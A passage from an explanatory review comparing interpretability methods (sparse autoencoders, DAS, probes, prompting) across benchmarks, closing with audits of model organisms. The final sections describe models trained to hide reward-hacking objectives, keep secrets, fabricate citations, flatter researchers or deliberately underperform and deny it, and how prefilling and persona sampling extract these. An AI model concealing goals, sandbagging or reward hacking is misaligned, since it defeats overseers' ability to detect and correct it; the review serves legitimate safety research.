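| Position of the answer, color questions, Gemma-2 | 77 (93) | 63 (84) | 51 (65) | 44 (77) |
| Position of the answer, easier ARC questions, Gemma-2 | 76 (88) | 63 (80) | 54 (70) | 43 (74) |
| Letter of the answer, color questions, Gemma-2 | 95 (97) | 84 (99) | 73 (90) | 61 (100) |
| Carry, Llama-3.1 | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |
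| Continent of a city, Gemma-2 | 75 (85) | 66 (71) | 64 (72) | 48 (62) |

DAS had the best average on every task. SAE latents did no better than neurons. Their average across layers was lower in 15 of the paper's 16 comparisons and equal in the other. At the best layer, they scored one point higher than neurons for two of the RAVEL variables on Gemma-2, which is too little to matter. The color questions have only 50 examples in each test set, so a gap of a few points there could be chance, but the methods rank in the same order on ARC, which has more than a thousand.

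This is a serious result against SAEs, since their main promise is to find better units than neurons. But the test puts them at a disadvantage. An SAE never reconstructs an activation perfectly, and after each swap MIB adds back the part the SAE missed, taken from the original input, so any information about the variable in that part can't change. The table gives some evidence that this matters. For the position of the answer, swapping selected latents at their best layer did worse than swapping the whole activation, on both color and ARC questions and for both Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1. A mask that selected every latent should come close to a whole swap, unless the missing part holds something important. Training may also have chosen poor masks.

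MIB also doesn't reward methods for using few units or units that a person can understand. Masks weren't penalized for size, so a mask over neurons could select hundreds of entries, none of which means anything by itself. People often choose an SAE in the hope of finding a few latents they can read and label. The scores show that latents are a poor way to make precise swaps, at least in these published SAEs, but they don't measure whether latents are easier to interpret.

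A low score in this track can mean that the method is bad or that the hypothesis is wrong. Every method did poorly on the carry test, and Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that these models may have no carry variable, or may represent it in a form that linear directions can't capture. There is some independent support for the idea that they have no carry variable. An earlier paper led by Yaniv Nikankin, who also co-wrote MIB, says in its title that language models "solve math with a bag of heuristics". If that is right, even a perfect method would fail the carry test, and passing it would be a reason to doubt a method.

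The Mary task shows the same difficulty in another form. Wang and colleagues had found four attention heads that steer GPT-2 small away from "John", using both the name itself and its position in the sentence. Mueller and colleagues fitted an equation that predicts the model's preference for the right name when someone reverses either signal:

preference = 0.069 + 2.018 × position + 0.687 × name

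Each signal is 1 normally and −1 when reversed. The intact model should score "Mary" about 2.8 higher than "John", and reversing the position signal alone should make it score "John" about 1.3 higher. DAS had a mean squared error of 2.20 in isolating the position signal, compared with 2.22 for selected neurons, so learning new directions hardly helped. Both errors correspond to a typical miss of about 1.5, which is large on a scale that runs from −2.6 to 2.8.

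### The BlackboxNLP shared task

The BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task, a competition at a workshop on analysing language models, invited researchers to enter new methods in either track. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports ten methods, eight for circuits and two for causal variables. These came from only four teams, three for circuits and one for causal variables. One circuit team included Arad and Belinkov, who helped to organise the competition, and eight of the nine people on the causal variable team had also worked on a different circuit team's entry.

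Several entries improved circuits by combining existing methods. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, averaged the scores that different methods give each connection. They also used quick attribution scores to start a slower method that learns which connections to prune. A hybrid of the two approaches had the competition's highest CPR for GPT-2 small on the Mary task, 2.43, compared with 1.85 for attribution patching with integrated gradients on inputs.

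Nikankin and colleagues, including Arad and Belinkov, changed how to choose connections once a method has scored them. They noticed that the same connection can help on some examples and hurt on others, so they repeatedly resampled the training data and dropped connections whose effect changed sign. They then reserved a fixed share of the circuit for the most helpful connections and filled the rest with those that had the largest effects, whether helpful or harmful.

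Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, scored entire paths from input to output instead of single connections. This method worked well for GPT-2 small on the Mary task, with a CMD of 0.02, but for Qwen-2.5 on the same task the CMD was 0.57, not far from the 0.72 of a random circuit.

Arad and colleagues write that all the submissions matched or beat the strongest baselines. The Qwen-2.5 result is one exception. Another is Llama-3.1 on the color questions, where Nikankin's team got a CMD of 0.45, worse than the 0.14 from attribution patching with integrated gradients. Arad and colleagues found no clear winner, because the best method depended on the measure.

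The size of the gains is also uncertain. Arad and colleagues say all their circuit scores come from the private test set, but their baseline scores match those Mueller and colleagues published for the public set. Some of the improvements shrink when measured against the published private scores. On the Mary task, Nikankin's team had CPR scores of 1.89 for GPT-2 small, 1.71 for Qwen-2.5 and 3.01 for Gemma-2, against private baselines of 1.89, 1.73 and 3.03. That is no gain on those three models, although the team had a clear one on Llama-3.1 (2.39 against 2.04). Against the private baselines, the hybrid method still beat integrated gradients on GPT-2 small, but its lead over exact patching fell from 0.13 to 0.04.

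In the causal variable track, both entries extended DAS by adding non-linear functions during training. The simpler entry passes the features through a function that squashes large values, and the other adds a small neural network. On Llama-3.1, the simpler entry raised the RAVEL scores from 75 to 84 for continents, from 58 to 70 for countries and from 63 to 72 for languages. The neural network entry did about as well. Neither solved the carry problem. The simpler entry scored 53 on Llama-3.1, against 54 for ordinary DAS, and the team submitted no carry result for the other.

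The baseline carry scores for Gemma-2 are also uncertain. Mueller and colleagues published 56 for DAS and 42 for selected neurons, but Arad and colleagues give 31 and 33 and don't explain the change. By the later figures, DAS would not lead on that variable. Arad and colleagues said the leaderboard would stay open after the competition, which would let outside researchers test these results on the private examples.

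### Does DAS win because it trains for the test?

The training objective for DAS is almost the same as MIB's score. DAS learns directions that make the language model agree with the causal model after a swap, and MIB measures how often the two models agree. Mueller and colleagues concede that DAS's lead is unsurprising, because no other baseline learns its units from the causal model.

Training on the measured quantity is fair if the test examples are new, and MIB's separate test sets make it difficult to do well by memorising examples. The training also doesn't affect the comparison between neurons and SAE latents, since both use masks with the same kind of training. The DAS result shows that a researcher with enough labelled pairs can find directions that carry much of the relevant information, but not that DAS would beat an SAE for someone who has no such pairs. For some variables, DAS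 could also use hundreds of directions or more.

A harder problem, which probes share, is that the method might create the variable it is meant to find. Suppose an activation contains the digits 7 and 5 but no carry. A sufficiently flexible function could compute the carry from the digits and, when someone changed the carry, translate that change into digits that produce the expected answer. The swap would then succeed even though the model never used a carry.

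Ordinary DAS can only choose directions, so this risk is greater for the non-linear methods that improved on it. Arad and colleagues call for more controls, citing work by Denis Sutter and others which suggests that such methods can find potentially any variable, including ones that aren't in the model. The large gains on RAVEL may therefore be progress, or they may come from functions that compute more of the result themselves. The simpler function did about as well as the more flexible one, which is mildly reassuring but doesn't settle the question.

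One possible control is to run the same search on a network with random weights, as Heap and colleagues did with SAEs. Another is to give the method a causal model known to be false and see how high it scores. MIB's circuit track includes random circuits as a control, but MIB has no equivalent for variables. Comparing a method with swapping the whole activation shows whether the method isolates a variable better than no method at all, but not whether the network contains that variable.

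### Why names, sums and multiple choice?

Mueller and colleagues chose tasks, such as identifying an indirect object, to cover different kinds of reasoning, levels of difficulty and answer formats, and to mix familiar and unfamiliar problems. They didn't choose them as examples of dangerous behaviour. The colour questions, for example, contain all the information needed to answer them, so they test how a model handles multiple choice without also testing what it knows. For the causal variable track, they mostly chose causal models with some support from earlier research.

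MIB's argument for its relevance to safety is indirect. MIB notes that many approaches to safety and robustness involve locating something inside a model, so better ways of locating things should help. This is plausible, but it assumes that a method that can find the position of an answer can also find whatever makes a model deceive its users. The benchmark doesn't test that assumption, and its results give some reason to doubt it. The same methods did much better on multiple choice than on the carry, which is about as simple and well defined as any variable in the benchmark.

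MIB's format makes safety problems difficult to include. A deception task would need pairs of prompts that differ in whether the language model intends to deceive, and a causal model that predicts the language model's output when someone swaps that intention. The language model would also have to deceive often enough to study. Researchers can easily meet the first two requirements for addition because they know what a carry is and how it affects a sum. For deception, a researcher would have to justify each pair and each prediction, and if a method scored low, she would not know whether the method or her theory of deception had failed.

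MIB also tests only whether a method can locate a variable that someone has already named. DAS, like a probe, can't help an investigator who doesn't know what is wrong with a model. With an SAE, she could at least browse the latents for something unexpected. SAEs might be worth using for this despite their low scores, but neither track measures whether they help.

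## Do the methods beat prompting, fine-tuning and simple probes?

An interpretability method can do well on SAEBench or MIB and still be no help to someone who could get the same result with a prompt. To be useful, it has to add something to the best alternative available to a person with the same data and the same access to the model. If B is the set of tools that person already has and m is the new method, its usefulness on a task is

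gain = S(B with m) − S(B)

where S is the score, on new examples, of whichever tool did best on a separate validation set.

A method can be useful without winning on average. Suppose an ordinary probe scores 0.9 on one task and 0.7 on another, while a probe trained on SAE latents scores 0.7 and 0.9. Their averages are equal, but someone who has both and can tell which to use would average 0.9, a gain of 0.1. Adding a method can also lower the average, because a poor method sometimes does best on the validation set by luck and gets chosen.

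The result depends heavily on what B contains, as Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, discovered when they tried to explain an earlier success. An Anthropic team had reported that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes won on only 2.2% of their datasets when both kinds of probe read just the last token of each text. They then let the SAE probe use each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, as the Anthropic team had done, and its win rate rose to 19.6%. Finally, they gave the ordinary probe a way to read the whole text too:

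score = Σₜ aₜ (xₜ · v)

Here xₜ is the activation at token t, v is a learned direction for the concept, and the weights aₜ, which add up to 1, come from a second learned direction that identifies the relevant tokens. When both the SAE probes and the baselines could use either the last token or all tokens, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%. More than half of the apparent advantage had come from comparing a probe that used the whole text with one that used only the last token.

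### How AxBench works

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs with a wide range of alternatives on two tasks: detecting a concept in a text and steering a model to talk about it. They acknowledge grants from Open Philanthropy. Like SAEBench, AxBench had the funder's support but can't have resulted from its request, which launched a month after the paper's release in January 2025.

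AxBench starts from written descriptions of concepts. Wu and colleagues took these from Neuronpedia, a website with automatically written labels for the latents of Gemma Scope, Google's collection of SAEs trained on its Gemma models. They sampled 500 labels for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. Every concept therefore comes with a latent that supposedly represents it. The SAEs benefit from this if the labels are right, but wrong labels put them at a disadvantage.

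For each concept, GPT-4o mini writes 72 responses to ordinary instructions that include the concept in each response. The Gemma model under test writes another 72 without being told about the concept. Methods that need training data use these 144 examples. The test set has about 72 examples per concept and includes hard negatives, which use a related word in a different sense. For a concept about rivers, a hard negative might mention a bank that lends money.

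In the detection task, each white-box method scores every token, and AxBench combines the token scores into one score for the passage. It then measures detection by AUROC, the chance that a passage with the concept scores higher than one without it.

In the steering task, Gemma answers ten instructions unrelated to the concept, such as a request for travel advice when the concept is the Golden Gate Bridge. Most white-box methods steer Gemma by adding a direction to its activations. AxBench tries 14 strengths, picks the best one for each concept on five of the instructions, and reports the score on the other five. For the prompting baseline, a language model writes a prompt telling Gemma to include the concept, and AxBench puts this prompt before the instruction.

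A language model then rates each response 0, 1 or 2 on whether it includes the concept (c), follows the instruction (i) and reads fluently (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

or 0 if any rating is 0. A fluent response that mentions the bridge but ignores the question would get 2, 2 and 0. Its overall score is 0, whereas an ordinary average would be 1.33. This matters because strong steering damages the model. Wu and colleagues found that every method followed instructions less well as they increased its strength.

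### Prompting won at steering

The table shows the main results, averaged over layers. Detection scores run from 0 to 1 and steering scores from 0 to 2.

| Method | What it does | Detection | Steering, 2B | Steering, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Asks a language model in words | 0.929 | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT | Fine-tunes small edits to activations | – | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning | Retrains all the weights (20 concepts only) | – | 0.68 | – |
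| LoRA | Fine-tunes small additions to the weights | – | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 | Learns one direction for detection and steering together | 0.938 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference in means | Subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it | 0.942 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| SAE | Uses the latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| SAE-A | Uses the latent that best detects the concept in the training set | 0.917 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
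| Linear probe | Trains a classifier on activations | 0.940 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Word counts | Trains a classifier on which words appear | 0.914 | – | – |

Prompting had the best average steering score, although LoReFT matched it on the smaller model. Prompting scored about 50% higher on the larger model than on the smaller one, while the methods that add a direction scored about the same or worse. This would be expected if larger models follow instructions better, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

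The SAEs were trained without labelled examples, while most of the methods they were compared with used 144 per concept. This difference does not fully explain the SAEs' low scores, because prompting also used no labelled examples and scored more than six times as high on the larger model. SAE-A uses the labelled examples to choose a latent, which closed 90% of the gap to the best detection method but did not improve steering at all. The detection result shows that the dictionaries often contained a latent that tracked the concept, even when the published label pointed to a worse one.

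The detection scores are less informative than they look. A classifier that only counts words, with no access to the model, did about as well as SAE-A. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that word counting exploits statistical biases in generated text. In the training set, GPT-4o mini wrote the texts with the concept and Gemma wrote the texts without it, so a classifier could learn to recognise the writer. The hard negatives limit this shortcut because GPT-4o mini wrote those too.

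Detection is also the only task on which white-box methods beat prompting, by 0.942 to 0.929. The winning method is about as simple as a white-box method can be. However, it had labelled examples and the prompted model didn't, so its small lead doesn't show that it would beat the best alternative given the same data.

### Were the latents badly chosen?

SAE-A's failure at steering suggests that the latent that best detects a concept is often not the one that makes a model produce it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) use this difference to defend SAEs in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. They distinguish input features, which respond to certain words in the text, from output features, which make certain words more likely to come next.

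To tell them apart, they list the 20 tokens that a latent's direction most favours, according to the matrix that turns the model's last activation into scores for tokens. They then give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", and greatly amplify the latent. The output score is

(1 − r/V) × p

minus the same quantity without the amplification. Here p is the probability of whichever of the 20 tokens now ranks highest, r is its rank, and V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The score is close to 1 if the latent makes one of its own tokens almost certain.

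One latent in layer 8 is active on the word "primary" but has an output score of almost 0. When Arad and colleagues amplified it strongly, the model repeated the word "school", as if continuing from "primary". A latent in layer 22 favours the word "hair" and has an output score of 0.81. At the right strength, it led the model to describe a girl in a crowd with messy hair. High output scores were rare in the early layers and much more common in the last third of the model.

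Arad and colleagues then repeated the AxBench steering test on Gemma-2-9B, keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1. The SAE average rose from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. AxBench's published scores for LoRA at those layers are 0.602 and 0.580, so SAEs came much closer to fine-tuning. They were still far below prompting, which scored about 1.07.

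Arad and colleagues claim a two- to threefold improvement, which overstates the filter's effect. They compare the filtered latents with Wu and colleagues' SAE scores of 0.191 and 0.140, but the SAEs scored higher than that even without the filter when Arad and colleagues reran the test. They suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge may explain the difference. Compared with this rerun, the filter multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31. They took the other methods' scores from Wu and colleagues' paper, and those might also have risen in a rerun.

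Filtering also changes the comparison, because dropping a latent also drops its concept. The filtered average covers only the concepts that these SAEs steer well, while the averages for LoRA and prompting cover all the concepts. This matters to a developer who needs to steer a particular concept and can't substitute an easier one. In a separate experiment, even a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of latents.

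Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, blame the labels instead. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each latent and tag, they measured how well the share of a post's tokens that activate the latent predicts the tag. They discarded rare tags and latents with very low output scores, then kept the 50 best matches. For several of the forums, steering Gemma-2-9B with these latents worked about as well as LoRA did in AxBench's published results. Removing the output score made only a modest difference, so most of the improvement seems to come from accurate labels.

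This is good evidence that AxBench understated what SAEs can do. But Jørgensen and Hansen also selected the concepts that suited their SAEs, and prompting did better on the tags than on Neuronpedia's labels, which suggests that the tags were easier. Their method also needs thousands of tagged posts. Someone with that much data could fine-tune the model on it instead, but the LoRA scores in the comparison come from different concepts and much less data. Jørgensen and Hansen accept that SAE steering is still not fully competitive with prompting. They describe it as "controlled damage" to the model and see more value in using it to check labels. For example, if amplifying a latent makes the model talk about baseball, that is causal evidence for the label "baseball".

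More recent work also supports the view that selection matters. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing the latents most correlated with a behaviour is a suboptimal way to steer it, and that latents pointing in a similar direction to a probe can work comparably well. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) partly predicted how hard a latent is to steer from how crowded its part of the dictionary is, with a rank correlation of up to −0.55. They call this evidence preliminary, and the prediction weakened in deep layers. Better selection could make SAEs more competitive with other white-box methods, but none of these results shows them beating prompting on concepts that can be described in words.

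### SAE probes on 113 datasets

Prompting is hard to beat at steering because developers train models to follow instructions. SAEs have a better chance at probing. An ordinary probe takes thousands of activation values as inputs and may fit accidental patterns in its training data. If SAE latents match real concepts, a probe restricted to a few of them should fit fewer of these patterns, especially when the data are poor.

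Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE probes with ordinary classifiers on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline appeared on a front page. They ran each text through Gemma-2-9B and took the activation at the last token. Their SAE probes worked like SAEBench's sparse probing, but with 16 or 128 latents. The baselines were five kinds of classifier trained directly on the activation, including logistic regression and a small neural network. The researchers repeated the core experiments on Llama-3.1-8B.

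Their main measure is the gain defined above, which they call the "quiver of arrows". This measure doesn't work when the validation data are misleading, so they compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression when labels were wrong or the test data had shifted.

| Condition | What they varied | Effect of using SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Up to 1,024 training examples | Slightly worse |
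| Scarce data | From 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average improvement |
| Unbalanced classes | From 5% to 95% positive examples | No average improvement |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the labels flipped at random | No average improvement |
| Shifted test data | Eight datasets with translated or altered test texts | Often worse |

Under standard conditions, an SAE probe scored best on the validation data for 14 of the 113 datasets, yet adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. In the harder conditions, SAE probes looked best on up to 40 datasets but still produced no average gain. Reporting only the datasets where SAE probes looked best could have led to a very different conclusion.

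The failure on shifted data is the most surprising, since that is where a real concept should have helped most. One task was to detect the phrase "living room". A single latent, active on mentions of living rooms, did this almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the texts into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64. The latent was more active on the English phrase than on any translation they checked. Its label was accurate for English text but did not mention this difference between languages.

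Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs released between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs scored slightly higher on probing, but the trend was not statistically significant, even though reconstruction at a given sparsity had improved over the same period. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the same project, therefore questions whether reconstruction is a good proxy for the tasks people care about. The comparison is one of the few direct checks on whether better proxy scores lead to better results on a practical task.

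### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

In a post on their negative results, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team describe a task closer to safety. They trained probes to recognise when a user wants help with something harmful, even if a jailbreak disguises the request. They reasoned that if SAEs were to serve ambitious purposes later, they should make something possible now.

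The training data combined harmful requests from HarmBench with harmless ones from Alpaca. Smith and colleagues added four jailbreaks to make harmful requests look innocent. They also turned some alarming texts into harmless requests, for example by asking only for a word count. The final test used different sources of requests, two new jailbreaks and new harmless tasks, such as repeating the text in capitals. There were 4,046 training examples and 3,850 final test examples.

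An ordinary linear probe on layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the new kinds of request. No single SAE latent could fit even the training data as well. A probe on about 20 latents fitted the training data almost perfectly but did distinctly worse on the new requests, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Gemma Scope's SAEs had not been trained on real chat responses, so the team trained them further on chats, which closed only about half the gap.

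Some of the loss came from the SAEs' imperfect reconstructions. When Smith and colleagues trained an ordinary probe on the reconstruction instead of the original activation, its AUROC fell by less than 0.001 on the training data but by 0.048 on the new requests. In other words, the chance of ranking a harmless request above a harmful one rose from about 0.1% to about 5%. This would be a serious loss for a monitor that screens millions of requests, and a researcher who checked only the training data would have missed it.

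The ordinary probe was nearly perfect on this task, which left almost no room for SAEs to do better. Smith and colleagues would have accepted a close result from an SAE that worked differently, but the gap was too large. They offer several possible explanations, which the experiment can't distinguish between. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts that the model uses, in which case even a perfect SAE might fail. The SAEs may also have missed the right concepts, or learned misleading patterns just as well as the right ones.

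Sam Marks objected in the discussion of the post that the experiment was a poor test of SAEs. He argued that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not produce probes that generalise better, because the test also assumes that classifiers work better when they rely on only a few concepts. Smith and colleagues had already written that they were less sure an ideal SAE should win. The objection weakens the result as evidence about whether SAEs find true features. It does much less to defend their usefulness, because the linear probe is still the better choice for catching harmful requests.

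The team lowered the priority of fundamental SAE research because of several failures, including those on AxBench and in Kantamneni and colleagues' study, and known defects such as absorption. Its members thought the field had probably invested too much in SAEs, but they did not conclude that SAEs were useless.

For concepts that people can already name, these studies agree closely enough to support starting with a prompt to make a model talk about a subject, and with a prompt or an ordinary probe to detect one. Most of the evidence comes from Gemma-2 models with at most nine billion parameters, so SAEs for much larger models could do better. But prompting also improved with model size on AxBench, so SAEs would have to gain more from size than prompting does to change this advice.

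### Concepts that nobody has named

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) make the strongest defence of SAEs in *Position*, and they accept nearly all of this. They argue that the negative results come from tasks in which the researcher supplies the concept, such as "make the model discuss the Golden Gate Bridge", and that SAEs do better when the task is to find the concept. A researcher might ask which features of a headline predict clicks, or which concepts a model represents while it adds two numbers. She can't write a prompt about a concept she hasn't thought of, or label examples of it to train a probe.

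SAEs should lose to simple probes on known concepts, because an SAE's reconstruction contains no more information than the activation it came from. A probe on the latents therefore starts at a disadvantage. An SAE's advantage is that it produces a long list of candidate concepts before anyone has said what to look for.

Still, Peng and colleagues mostly support the distinction by sorting existing results, and a pattern found this way needs testing on new ones. They acknowledge that SAEs have had some successes with known concepts too. Tasks with no known concept also have baselines: a researcher could group similar texts by computer, read a sample herself, or ask a language model what distinguishes two sets of texts. To beat these baselines, an SAE would have to lead her to true findings that they miss, or to the same findings with less work.

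The probing studies contain small tests of this kind. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the SAE latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have scored well without learning anything about harm. They fixed this and other differences before the main experiment, so the SAE helped improve the data on which linear probes then outperformed it. They doubt they would have noticed the problem using only linear probes.

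Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar flaw in a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT. One latent separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82, but it was mainly active on punctuation. ChatGPT's texts ended in a full stop more often, and the human texts ended in a space more often. An ordinary probe could have revealed the same flaw. When they ran one over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it was most active on punctuation.

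This weakens the case for SAEs but doesn't defeat it, because Kantamneni and colleagues already knew what flaw the probe should reveal, and a known flaw is easier to find than a new one. An ordinary probe also gives a researcher only one direction to examine, which may mix several causes, whereas an SAE separates them into latents that she can check one at a time. Sites such as Neuronpedia have already labelled many of these latents.

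In another case, an SAE latent did better than the probes. CoLA is a standard set of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that was active on ungrammatical text and often disagreed with the labels, apparently because the labels were wrong. They asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority disagreed with 25% of the labels. On sentences with wrong labels, the latent was considerably more accurate than a probe trained on the CoLA labels, which makes sense because the SAE had learned the latent without seeing them. But an ordinary probe's disagreements with the labels also pointed to many of the errors, so a researcher could have discovered the problem without the SAE.

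Another participant in the discussion with Marks thought SAEs could help people form hypotheses, but said it was unclear whether they did so better than methods that don't need access to the model's internals or don't need expensive training beforehand. A fair test would ask investigators to find a problem that nobody has described to them, and compare what they find with and without an SAE. Audits of models with hidden objectives come closer to this than AxBench or any of the probing studies.

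### When a model has something to hide

Prompting works on AxBench because Gemma follows instructions, which a model that was concealing information might not do. Asking such a model whether it believes its own answer would produce another answer that might be dishonest, and telling it to be honest might change its output without stopping the concealment. White-box methods could have an advantage here even if they do worse in every comparison on ordinary subjects such as baseball.

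Marks makes a related argument about probes. He attributes only about 35% of the value of interpretability to discovering unexpected problems, and thinks most of it lies in overseeing a model's thinking "despite not having data that isolates that cognition". For example, one model might tell people what it believes is true, while another tells them what they already believe. If the labelers are right about every example, the two models behave identically, and no probe trained on those labels can separate them. A researcher who understood the latents involved could perhaps tell which model they had.

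Marks gives an example from his own research, on the task that SAEBench's SCR metric was developed from. He and his colleagues used their own judgement to pick the latents for gender, so they didn't need the examples labelled by gender that an ordinary probe would have required. But someone later found that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well. Marks says this makes him less confident that the method would succeed on harder problems, though he still thinks the argument is right in principle.

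The argument supports white-box methods in general more than it supports SAEs. In Anthropic's audit of Sonnet 4.5, steering may have done something that prompting could not, since a prompt assuring the model that the situation was real might have made it more suspicious. But a researcher can find a direction for awareness of being tested without training an SAE, by comparing activations from two sets of prompts, as the difference-in-means method does.

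It is also unclear how often people will lack the data they need. Someone replying to Marks doubted that this would happen in practice if developers put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability. For example, developers could include questions that most people get wrong, so that a model that flatters its users would answer differently from an honest one. AxBench and the probing studies can't settle this, because they all use cases where someone could supply the labels and the model had no reason to hide the answer.

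## Tests on hidden objectives, secrets and lies

To study concealment, researchers train a flaw or a secret into a model and then train the model to deny it. They call the result a model organism. Because they know what they planted, they can check whether an investigator has found it, and compare investigators who have white-box tools with those who don't. These tests come closer than the other benchmarks to the work a safety team would do.

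### From human teams to automated auditors

Much of this research follows an auditing game that Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training without doing what the scores should reward. They also trained it to resist attempts to make it reveal this objective. Four human teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

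The game shows that people can find an objective that a model has learned to conceal, but it is weaker evidence of how they should look for one. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, count it among the studies in which tools that read activations, such as SAEs, clearly helped. But four teams are too few to tell how much a tool helped and how much depended on the skill of the people using it, and nobody can rerun the game with the same people once they know the answer. In a different game that Sheshadri and colleagues mention, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. This suggests that finding some flaws may require access to a model's internals, though not that such access would be enough.

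Later studies mostly replaced the human teams with language models, which can repeat an investigation as often as researchers like.

### Three kinds of secret

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of models to keep secrets. The Taboo models give hints about a word, such as "gold", but never say it. The word does not appear in their training data, so they must infer it from the hints they learn to give. Another model follows instructions written in Base64, which encodes text as letters and digits, but refuses to reveal what they say. The User Gender models answer questions as if the user were a woman (or, in one version, a man) while denying that they know the user's gender.

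The auditor was a small language model that received the output of one technique and a description of the kind of secret to look for. It had one guess at the Taboo word or the user's gender, and five guesses at the coded instruction.

The simplest effective technique is prefilling. The investigator writes the opening of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. Another technique, user persona sampling, has the model write the user's next message instead of its own. The idea is that the model learned secrecy as part of its role as an assistant and may not keep the secret when writing as someone else.

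Among the white-box techniques, the logit lens takes an activation from a middle layer and converts it directly into scores for possible next tokens, skipping the remaining layers. This can expose a word that later layers suppress. For SAEs, Cywiński and colleagues ranked latents by

score = average activation × log(1/d)

where d is how often the latent is active in general. A latent that is active on one token in 10,000 gets about 13 times the weight of one that is active on every second token. Without this correction, the auditor would mostly see latents for punctuation and other things that occur everywhere.

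Prefilling, which elicits the secret in the model's output, did best overall. The logit lens and SAEs helped less but consistently beat simple baselines. In some examples, which Cywiński and colleagues picked for clarity, a User Gender model denied knowing the user's gender while its activations strongly indicated "female".

The ranking may depend on which attacks the models were trained to resist. Cywiński and colleagues trained the models against prompts that try to trick the assistant into revealing its secret, and did not expect such prompts to work well. A developer, or a model that concealed something without being trained to, might guard against prefilling too. The auditor also had information about the kind of secret it was looking for, which a real auditor lacks.

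### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues addressed both problems. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to act as a fictional model, PRISM-4, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, another invents citations on AI safety, and another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers.

Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. In transcript distillation, the model learns from 3,000 conversations that show the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. In synthetic document fine-tuning, it learns from 40,000 invented documents about tests in which PRISM-4 behaved this way. The models often confessed when asked, so the team collected prompts and prefills that produced confessions, had a language model rewrite the replies to remove them, and trained the models on the rewritten replies. For half of the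 models, they also used the original confessions as examples of what not to say, which made concealment stronger. With 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two levels of concealment, there are 56 models.

The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the target, and in most configurations it had one other tool. After producing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if another language model judged any of them correct. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for every target and tool.

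| What the agent had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with a helper model: the target continues raw text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User persona sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user persona sampling or prefilling, without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
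| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper model writes many varied inputs, runs them on the target and returns the results. The three techniques were useless without it. No white-box tool matched the three techniques when they used the helper. On models trained on documents with weaker concealment, the five white-box tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%, but on models with stronger concealment they lowered it by between three and four percentage points. SAEs and the logit lens helped little on any type of model.

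The success of the winning tool, text completion with a helper, also varied widely with how the models were trained. It succeeded on 86.6% and 82.6% of runs with the two groups of document-trained models, so it must have averaged only about 31% on the others. Having a model continue raw text is naturally a good way to recover documents it has read. On the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and had stronger concealment, nine of the twelve tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 points.

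SAEs had one clear success, on a document-trained model that is sceptical of AI regulation. The agent found the flaw in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 8 of 16 with an SAE. Latents related to AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. But it succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and in 15 with each of two black-box tools. Sheshadri and colleagues had developed their tools on 12 models, including this one, so the result may overstate how well all of the tools work.

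### Why a good tool may not help an agent

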